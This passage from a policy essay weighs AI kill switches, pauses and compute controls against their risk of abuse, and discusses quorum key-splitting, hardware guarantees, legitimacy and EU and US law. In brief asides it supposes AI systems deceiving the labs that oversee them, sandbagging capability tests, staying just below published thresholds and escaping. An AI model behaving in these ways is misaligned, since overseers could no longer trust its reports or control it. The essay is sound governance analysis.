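The five-year control did well in the example because it removed as much risk as the 20-year one, which is a generous assumption. If developers build the same dangerous system as soon as the control ends, r is zero, and the world has accepted 1.5 points of abuse risk for a five-year delay that has some value but doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

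The five-year control breaks even only if it permanently removes at least 15% of the original risk, half of what the example assumed. It might do that if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safe, or if governments use it to protect computer networks and prepare for pandemics.

The effect of a pause also depends on who joins it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year global pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

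A short pause could even increase the danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training is on hold, developers may make a sudden leap when the pause ends, and society will have had less time to get used to weaker systems. The risk of abuse can also outlast the control. The Greek wiretapping equipment worked without any legal authority, so T should count all the years in which somebody could use a control, including time on standby.

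### The cost of doing without better AI

A control that holds back AI also holds back its benefits. Calling these lost benefits B, the control is worth having if

m × r × H > [1 − (1 − a)^T] × A + B

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case that B is large. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

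This compares averages and does not establish that a 97% risk is acceptable. Few people would take a bet with a 97% chance of immediate death, however long the winners lived. Bostrom's later models account for this reluctance and for safety research that makes a delayed launch less dangerous. In these models, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many cases, the models' best strategy is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers could learn fastest by studying the actual system. That plan requires somebody able and willing to enforce a pause at the right moment.

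A rough calculation shows that B could change the result. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population each year. If superintelligence could start preventing nearly all those deaths today, a five-year delay would add about 3.8 points of harm on a scale where the death of everyone now alive is 100. The five-year control in the example had a margin of only 1.5 points, so it would do more harm than good.

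But nobody can launch such a system today, and new medicines take years to reach patients. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations. If their loss makes extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, the same delay is equivalent to only about 0.4 points. Bostrom expects old and sick people to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

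### How much abuse a control would add

An estimate of abuse-of-oversight risk should count only abuse that would not happen without the oversight measure. If a government already reads its critics' messages and tracks their phones, a register of AI chips may not help it much in targeting them.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that controls built into chips could give a monitoring agency extensive information about companies and the public, and perhaps control over what people do with AI. But they call the extra harm from these controls "unclear", because authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship.

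Suppose a country has a 1% yearly chance of falling into severe repression, and a control raises that to 1.1%. Then a is 0.1 percentage points, and over 20 years the formula gives about 2 percentage points of added abuse risk. At that level, the control in the example would be worth having. A critic who used the full 1.1% for a would be including the 1% risk that exists without the control.

However, an unclear effect is not necessarily a small one. The comparison with facial recognition is reasonable for a system that only monitors chips. It works less well for a chip that stops working without a licence, because censorship does not give a government the power to switch off a company's computers. The argument is weakest in a free country, where the government has fewer surveillance and censorship tools already in place.

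O'Gara and colleagues suggest monitoring only the highest-risk hardware and reviewing the rules at least once a year. They also suggest that chips could enforce agreed limits themselves instead of reporting to a regulator. This would protect privacy, but whoever set the limits would still have a great deal of control. Monitoring could also increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because companies might race harder if it leaked one developer's discoveries to another, or if they merely feared that it would.

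### Linked risks and permanent harms

The usefulness of a control and the chance of its abuse both depend on the overseer, but the formula treats them as separate. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to be honest or corrupt. An honest overseer would remove 60% of the catastrophe risk and never abuse the power. A corrupt one would remove none of the risk and add 0.6% a year to the chance of abuse. On average, these are nearly the same numbers as in the first example, and over 20 years the control again looks like a bad idea.

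But the average combines two very different results. The honest overseer removes 6 points of risk and adds none, whereas the corrupt one only adds risk, about 11 points. Finding out which kind of overseer a country has, and being able to remove a bad one, may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of m. A corrupt overseer could also make catastrophe more likely by exempting its own dangerous project, in which case r is negative.

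The formula also treats every harm as final. Extinction is, but people can often reverse abuse, as they did within weeks when officials in Zhengzhou misused the health codes. This difference favours a control that a legislature can repeal over a gamble that it cannot undo. The advantage disappears if AI lets a ruler stay in power permanently, or if a pause becomes a permanent ban.

People also disagree about whether permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks most people under tyranny would still have lives worth living might rate it a quarter as bad as extinction. The 20-year control would then add the equivalent of about 1.5 points of harm instead of 5.8, and would be worth having.

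### MIRI's case for a long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, has published a draft treaty that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which could take decades. The draft is much stricter than a pause on the largest projects:

- It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as many.
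- Smaller runs above 10^22 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s has to move to a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own them.
- Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or the treaty harder to verify.

People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, which would reduce B.

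MIRI wants to limit research in order to keep r high for a long time. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to look at home computers. Restricting research avoids this, but governments would have to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research, partly through interviews. These measures make the treaty more effective but also give officials more opportunities for abuse.

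MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. If m is 50% and r is still 30%, the benefit is 15 points, slightly more than the 14 points of abuse risk that the illustrative control would add over 50 years. Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a treaty. That is harder to defend if a is 0.3%, because even a control that removed the entire 10% would add 14 points of abuse risk over 50 years.

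The treaty's proposers do not accept that it would increase the risk of tyranny overall. They acknowledge that officials could misuse its monitoring, but they expect that without it a company will build superintelligence that perhaps one to ten people will control. On their view, a in the formula is negative for permanent tyranny. The argument is plausible if the treaty stops government projects as well as corporate ones. It is weaker for ordinary repression, because an official could use an interview about forbidden research to intimidate a critic.

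The draft treaty allows for correction, since members would review it every three years and could leave with 12 months' notice. But its governing council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so either country could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still investigate the other with its own intelligence agencies. As a last resort, the treaty would also allow targeted cyber or military attacks on projects to build superintelligence. Such an attack could start a war, which is another risk to weigh against the treaty's benefits.

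### Buterin's case for decentralised safeguards

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also thinks superintelligence could be disastrous, but he trusts central authorities less. He warns in *d/acc* (2025) that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He thinks a military would probably be responsible for any catastrophe caused by superintelligence, and he expects safety rules to exempt militaries by default. If he is right, r in the formula is low for any control that binds only companies.

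Buterin would first develop technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software, better indoor air and fast vaccine production. He would also make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses in an attack, giving them a strong reason to secure it. These measures add little risk of abuse. However, nobody could collect damages after extinction, and Buterin admits that liability does not solve the problem of militaries.

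If he became convinced the world needed something stronger, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Several international bodies would have to keep approving the use of industrial AI chips, and consumer devices would be exempt. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacency, which implies that r can be high even when T is short. He sees the cut as a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

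If the risk of abuse is 0.3% a year, a two-year cut would add about 0.6 percentage points of risk. To offset that, it would only have to remove 6% of a 10% misalignment risk. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into chips well before anyone needed it. If someone could abuse it at any time during ten years on standby, the added risk would rise to about 3 points. Buterin argues that just having the mechanism would do little harm to developers, which may be true as long as nobody misuses it.

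Some critics of centralised control are more pessimistic than Buterin. They think a is especially high when democracies are already weakening, and that permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because it could involve vast suffering. If tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, even the five-year control in the first example has expected benefits that only just equal its expected harms. Anyone who holds that view but still thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to look for controls that are much harder to abuse.

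## Dividing control so that no single overseer can abuse it

Splitting a control among several holders makes it harder to abuse, because none of them can use it alone. Under a quorum rule, written k of n, an action needs the agreement of at least k of n key holders. A law can create such a rule by requiring a vote, but a ruler with enough loyal officials may ignore the vote. Cryptography makes the rule harder to ignore. If a chip accepts only orders approved by three holders, an order from two of them will not work, however powerful they are.

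### How to split a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

A secret number, such as 7, can be split among three people so that any two can recover it. The person splitting it draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a random slope, say 4. The line's height is 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2 and 19 at x = 3, and each person gets one of these points. Any two people can redraw the line and read off the 7. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Requiring three people takes a parabola, which needs three points to fix, and larger quorums use curves that need more points.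 Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few points.

Holders can replace their pieces without changing the secret by drawing a new random curve through the same point on the axis. A thief who steals one piece before the replacement and another after it cannot combine them. This is useful for chips because a key wired into a chip may outlast the terms of office of the people who hold its pieces. But if enough former holders kept their old pieces, they could still combine them to recover the secret.

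The number of pieces of the key each person has also matters. Shamir describes a company in which any three executives can sign a cheque, but the president has three pieces and can sign alone. An AI control arranged like this would have many key holders but still depend on one person's honesty.

In Shamir's company, a device briefly reassembles the whole key to sign each cheque, so someone who had tampered with the device could copy the key. Threshold signatures avoid this because each holder uses a piece of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one "without ever reconstructing the keys" (ICMC, *Threshold Cryptography*, 2026). *The FROST Protocol* (Connolly, 2024) specifies one such method and notes that the security of these schemes generally assumes an attacker controls fewer holders than the quorum.

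In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask researchers for designs whose output can replace an ordinary signature. Petrie's on-chip off-switch could therefore use a divided key without any change to the chip, which would check the signature in the usual way. But such a signature need not reveal which key holders took part. Chips could instead check a separate signature from each holder, which would take more circuitry but show who had agreed. NIST, the US standards agency, was still hearing previews of the proposed designs in October 2026.

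### How many keys, and how independent

Suppose five people hold keys to a kill switch, and an outside interest captures each of them with probability 0.1, independently of the others. In a separate calculation, suppose each holder is willing to act in a real emergency with probability 0.9. The table shows how the results depend on the number of keys required.

| Keys required | Chance that captured holders can abuse the switch | Chance that too few holders act in an emergency |
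|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Suppose five people each hold a key, and each independently has a 90% chance of staying honest and a 90% chance of acting in an emergency. If one key is enough, the public is safe from abuse only if all five stay honest, and the chance of that is 0.9^5, or 59%. If all five keys are necessary, the chance that everyone acts in an emergency is also 59%. Requiring three keys makes both abuse and a failure to act unlikely.

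These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. If there is a 10% chance that a single event, such as a coup, captures all five holders at once, the chance of abuse is at least 10% however many keys the switch needs. Even a 1% chance of such an event would raise the risk from 0.9% to 1.8% when three of five keys are needed. Requiring four of seven keys would reduce that only to 1.3%, because the same event would capture all seven holders. Choosing holders with different governments, funders and computer systems is therefore usually better than adding more holders of the same kind.

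Holders can also fail together in an emergency. If all five rely on one laboratory's report, an AI system can mislead them all by deceiving that laboratory.

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons makes it hard for one rogue officer to launch a missile, but it does little to stop a president with bad intentions. At least two officers must cooperate to launch, and both answer to the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

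### What happens when nobody signs

A quorum can have opposite effects depending on what chips do by default. Chips in a default-on design keep running until k of n holders order them to stop, while chips in a default-off design stop unless k of n holders regularly renew permission.

Under a default-off design, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to shut the chips down. If four of five holders must renew, any two can stop every chip, so requiring broad agreement can let a minority force a shutdown. On the figures above, there is an 8.1% chance that two or more holders are captured and could do this.

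That may be what the designers want. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI may think one alarmed holder should be able to stop everything, while someone who mainly fears abuse will want a shutdown to need a majority. An attacker who blocks messages can keep default-on chips running during an emergency, but can also shut down default-off chips, which makes them a target for sabotage.

A law could set different thresholds for short and long shutdowns. For example, any one of five holders might be able to stop a model for 24 hours, but extending the shutdown would take three. There would be a 41% chance that a captured holder could stop the model for a day, but only a 0.9% chance that captured holders could extend the shutdown. Anyone who used the short power would have to lose it until the others restored it. Otherwise, one person could order a new shutdown every day.

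### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests a way to temporarily cut computing worldwide. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not let one device run without letting all the others run.

This protects well against selective abuse. The three bodies could not switch off a newspaper's computers and leave its rivals' running, and they would find it hard to exempt an army that used the same chips. They could publish the signatures for everyone to download, so they would not need to know who owned any chip. Buterin also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

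The same feature makes the scheme a poor emergency switch, though it is much better suited to a pause. The holders could not stop one runaway model without also stopping the chips that hospitals use, and a chip that had just received its signatures could run for another week.

Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto. If an outside interest has a 10% chance of capturing each body, there is a 27% chance that at least one captured body could halt the world's industrial AI. If each body had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign by accident in any given week, the chips would stop in about 14% of years. Accepting any two of the three signatures would cut that to about 0.02%, but a single alarmed body could then no longer force a pause.

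### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Buterin's three bodies could only let chips run or stop them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could apply more detailed rules. The guarantee processor, a monitor sealed in with each AI chip, could either only produce trustworthy reports or also block work that broke a rule, such as a very large training run without a safety test. A quorum of states could change the rules by signing a software update.

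Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest how the signing might work:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules.
2. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months, so that nobody can go on using an old one.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

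The third step stops any one approver from coercing the others by withholding its signature. Without it, a state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign anything and wait for its rivals' chips to lock.

But extensions can also be abused. Suppose three approvers all sign stricter rules, and two of them secretly extend the old rules for use in their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest making chips report which version they run, or keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the device's details to further research.

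Requiring every approver's consent makes it hard to use the rules against one country, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict they are. Requiring only a supermajority would avoid this, though the majority could then vote to slow down a type of chip that only one state uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for different approvals for different kinds of update. A security fix might then need fewer signatures than a new restriction.

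Aarne and Petrie suggest that if licences could disable a particular user's chips, a signature from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. A laboratory that had angered its own government could then get a licence from another state, but a reckless laboratory could do the same.

This hardware, like Petrie's off-switch, is not ready to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as conceptual, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

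Dividing the signing key also does little good if one country makes the processor and hides a way to bypass the key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also suggest closely inspecting a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

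### The 2026 call for multilateral authorisation

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, argues that no single government, company or regulator should be able to slow chips remotely, cancel their licences or restrict where they work. Each action would need signatures from several parties. The proposal would also include sunset clauses and give civil society groups formal seats, access to the records and the right to challenge decisions before an independent body.

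The proposal does not specify how many parties would have to sign, which makes a large difference on the arithmetic above. It also has a possible loophole, because chips would have to report regularly to a licensing authority and would lose some of their abilities if they missed a report. If one authority could reject or ignore valid reports, it could restrict a company's chips without asking the other parties. To prevent this, the quorum would have to cover decisions about failed reports as well as direct orders.

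### Letting the overseer learn less

An overseer that receives less information has less that can be misused or stolen. Petrie and colleagues describe how a company could prove that it had kept to a training limit without revealing how it trained its model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip. The processors then exchange signed, encrypted records and add up the total. The inspector receives only a signed statement that the training run used less than the permitted amount, and does not see the model, the data or the exact total.

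Similar methods might let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the company the test questions, which the company might use to train the model to pass. A model might still deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

Aarne and Petrie say these checks would not allow arbitrary surveillance, because a chip's user would always know what they were proving and could refuse. That is an advantage over secret monitoring. But a company that would lose its licence by refusing has little choice, so the law would still have to limit what officials can ask for.

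The checks also cannot reveal what someone intends to do with a result, such as whether a user searching for software flaws plans to fix or exploit them.

A system can also give its overseer less power to begin with. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections that could limit how many AI chips can work together. The limit would make very large training runs harder without affecting small groups of chips, and nobody would need to approve each job.

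### Public logs of orders

Secret orders are easier to abuse than public ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes recording every licence and enforcement action in a tamper-evident log. Each entry in such a log commonly includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would create a mismatch with the next. Buterin suggests a stronger version, in which a chip could require proof that its signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so secret signatures would not work.

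The web already has something similar. Browsers recognise genuine websites by their certificates, which approved companies issue. In 2011 hackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar, and created a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Major browsers now generally reject a certificate unless there is proof that its issuer has submitted it to public logs. In 2015 Google used such logs to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission.

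A log of AI shutdowns would need some secrecy, since an order might reveal a security flaw or warn an escaped model. The overseer could first publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the order, then release the full text a month later. Anyone could then check that the two matched, which would prove what the overseer had ordered and when. People would still need the evidence behind the order to judge whether it was justified.

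### The internet's root-key ceremonies

The internet system that links website names to numerical addresses has relied on a quorum since 2010. Computers use digital signatures to check that its records are genuine, and those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. A nonprofit called ICANN keeps copies of the key at two sites in the United States. About every three months, staff and volunteers from several countries meet at one of the sites to use it. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site normally have to take part. The participants follow a published script, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live.

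In February 2020 a safe's lock failed, and ICANN had to postpone a ceremony until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept volunteers from travelling. Some sent ICANN's staff the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and watched remotely, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. This was sensible, but it temporarily gave those keys to the organisation the volunteers were there to check.

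The drilled safe also shows that ICANN could physically get past some of its own locks, so the arrangement relies partly on outsiders noticing if it did so improperly. That works well for a routine task with an agreed script, which gives the volunteers little to argue about. Holders of an AI switch would have to decide whether an emergency was real while companies and governments pressed them for different answers. They might have only minutes, whereas ICANN could postpone its ceremony by several days because it had prepared signatures in advance.

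### How a state could get around a quorum

A government can threaten key holders or legally compel them. If three of five keys are enough and three holders live in one country, that country's government may only need to pressure its own residents. Designers should therefore count how many governments would have to cooperate, as well as how many people. Three international bodies may not be independent either if they get most of their money from the same government.

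A government can also seize chips on its territory and try to break their protections. The guarantee processor could erase its secret keys if someone opened its case, and perhaps permanently disable the chip. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that designers should aim to make tampering detectable, because they cannot expect to prevent it. Detection helps only if inspectors can visit the chips and other states are willing to respond.

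Finally, a state with its own chip industry can make chips that need nobody's permission. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but expect the change to be gradual enough for others to react. They use a simple model to ask when a state would prefer to stay in an agreement. Staying is worth 1 to the state, winning an AI race is worth U, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, the state stays when

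U × (1 − d) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state stays in the agreement as long as its chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to about 56%. The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it assumes defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement between states to verify one another's behaviour would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce shared rules. If a state breaks a verification agreement, its rivals can respond immediately with their own chips. Under shared rules, a state that unlocked its chips could race ahead while everyone else's remained restricted. But verification alone provides no shared switch to stop a runaway model.

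A quorum also offers no protection against an abuse that all the necessary holders want. Several governments might agree to block a program that dissidents use, for example. Aarne and Petrie propose a permanent set of basic permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could always run any program, and approvers could never withdraw permission for certain uses once they had granted it. These protections would be technically very difficult to include in early versions, so the first chips with shared rules might have to omit them.

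## What would make an authority over frontier AI legitimate

Splitting a key among several governments stops any one of them from acting alone, but it doesn't give the group a right to decide who may train an AI model. Legitimacy is an authority's right to rule on a matter, not its ability to enforce its decisions. A gang that stole enough keys could switch off the world's AI chips, but it would have no right to. Philosophers disagree about where this right comes from, and their accounts imply different requirements for an AI regulator.

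### Three accounts of legitimacy

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for people who would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following its orders than by judging for themselves. For example, a lorry driver who wants to cross a bridge safely does better by obeying the weight limit than by guessing. Raz accepted that authority would therefore vary from person to person. An expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's view of which drugs are safe.

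An AI company could make the same argument, because its researchers usually understand its models better than officials do. The argument fails when one company's mistake can harm everyone. Suppose ten companies could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A regulator that is wrong 20% of the time is a worse judge than any of them, but if they all follow its judgment, the chance of a release falls to 20%.

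As Scott Hershovitz argued in 2003, Raz's account gives too little weight to how an authority makes its decisions. A dictator who silenced every critic but judged AI risks well could pass Raz's test. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, but preventing an AI catastrophe is presumably not one of them.

Philip Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) argues that people are unfree whenever they live at the mercy of someone else's will, even a good dictator's. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it and can contest its decisions. When a decision goes against them, they should be able to put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile ruler. By this standard, a regulator with the power to shut down AI systems is illegitimate if nobody could stop it from abusing that power, even if it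 never has.

Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that this kind of freedom is impossible. A public strong enough to control its officials is also strong enough to dominate a minority, and any body set up to restrain the public would itself need to be restrained. A majority could, for example, vote to cut an unpopular religious group off from AI services. Pettit's defenders can reply that entrenched rights make this much less likely, which is probably as much as any political system can offer.

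In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which no global electorate controls. They ask whether an institution respects basic human rights (minimal moral acceptability), whether it provides at least as much benefit as any feasible alternative would (comparative benefit), and whether it keeps to its own rules and goals (integrity). The institution must also give outsiders enough information to criticise it and its goals, and democratic states must continue to consent to it.

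An AI authority's comparative benefit is very hard to judge because, as with a pause, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence either way. The authority could claim enormous benefits without having to prove them.

### Seven conditions that outsiders can check

People can't tell whether they would do better by following a regulator unless they know when it acts and why. They can't contest an order without somewhere to take the complaint. These accounts therefore support a similar list of practical conditions, which a lawyer could check by reading the law and the orders made under it:

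- *Authorisation*: a legislature created the power before anyone used it.
- *Triggers*: the law states in public what must happen before an order.
- *Reasons*: the overseer explains each order to the people it affects.
- *Review*: someone independent can overturn an order within days.
- *Equal application*: the rules also bind the government's own AI.
- *Expiry*: each order ends on a set date unless someone justifies renewing it.
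- *Remedy*: the victim of a wrongful order gets compensation or some other redress.

The June order against Anthropic did badly on this list. Its legal authority was doubtful, and it came with no explanation or end date.

The listed conditions are not enough to make an authority legitimate. A parliament could pass a law that openly allows a minister to shut down any model that criticises the president, with prompt hearings and full compensation for mistakes. The law would meet most of the conditions but fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of respect for human rights.

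Most of the conditions do not slow the response to an emergency. A legislature can write the triggers, expiry date and compensation rules years beforehand, and independent review causes delay only if it has to come before the order. Giving reasons for an order is harder to reconcile with secrecy, since an explanation might reveal a security flaw. Publishing the triggers also lets a company keep its model just below a threshold, and a deceptive model might do this on its own.

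### How courts handle urgent orders

Courts have long dealt with cases too urgent to wait for a hearing. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if serious harm would happen before a hearing. The judge must explain in writing what the harm is and why the other side had no notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause. The person it restrains can ask to end it on two days' notice. The applicant usually has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt.

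Officials can sometimes act without a judge's approval. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could destroy 47 barrels of poultry it considered rotten without holding a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 the court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous coal mining at once. Officials had to answer a mine operator's request for relief within five days, and the operator could then go to court.

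Like the mining law, the AI Kill Switch Act sets a five-day limit, so an American court might well accept its basic sequence of shutdown first and appeal later. But the Act treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal, whereas the mining law required a decision. The U.S. House text also entitles a company to notice and a chance of a hearing before a fine, but not before or soon after a shutdown, which could cost far more.

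Courts have also partly addressed the problem of secret evidence. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that the government could withhold some evidence when restricting a terrorism suspect's movements, but had to tell the suspect enough about the allegations to answer them. Similarly, an AI authority could tell a company that its model had broken into two power companies on a certain date, while keeping the method secret.

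### The European Commission's power to withdraw models

The European Union already has a power of this kind over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate their providers and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

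*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request measures that reduce a systemic risk. Article 93 does not attach that condition to a recall, which is a harsher measure but only has to meet the vaguer standard of "necessary and appropriate". A court might decide that the same condition applies to both.

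In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added a faster route. The Commission can now order a company to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it has made an initial finding that the company has broken the AI Act.

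The regulation sets no time limit on these urgent orders. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allow similar orders, but only for a specified period. It is hard to see why AI companies should have less protection, and a time limit would be easy to add.

A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the evidence. The regulation doesn't extend those rights to urgent orders. But the EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for binding decisions, and a company can ask the EU courts to suspend a decision while they hear the case. The treaties also allow claims for damages, though the company has to show a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

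When it inspects a company under the same regulation, the Commission can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to a model's weights. It can also make the company stop logging what the inspectors do, so that the company can't learn their test questions. But a hacker using an inspector's account would then leave fewer traces. An independent body could keep the logs instead.

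By Raz's standard, the Commission also needs enough expertise to make its judgements worth following. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the Commission enforces these rules. That prevents companies from looking for a lenient national regulator, but it leaves no other regulator to step in if a company captures the Commission.

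### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more ambitious American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. It would outlaw any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. A new cabinet department, with a board of expert advisers, would enforce the ban. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

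The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would begin immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies building advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

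Tying the end of the pause to staffing gives the overseer a lot of control over how long it lasts. A president could prolong the pause by leaving a few senior posts empty, or end it by filling the department with loyalists in a month and publishing weak rules. A fixed date for a vote in Congress would make both harder.

The bill would ban more than the definition of superintelligence suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that the ban would cover systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. It points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

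If every leading company is already breaking the law, officials can choose which one to prosecute. Pettit would call this domination even if the officials chose fairly, because each company would depend on their goodwill.

The sponsors have a reasonable answer to part of this. They want to stop today's leading companies, and a law that waits until superintelligence exists would come too late. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but notes that it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The department could keep the early trigger and reduce its own discretion by publishing the tests and scores that count as proof of each trait.

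It is less clear whether the ban would bind the government. The sponsors' summary applies it to any "person or entity" and does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the law indicates otherwise. A ban meant to stop a secret government project should therefore name the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

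### China's laws and standards

China has no single AI statute. Its main controls come from general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). That law also lets the government restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, a power that could serve as a crude kill switch.

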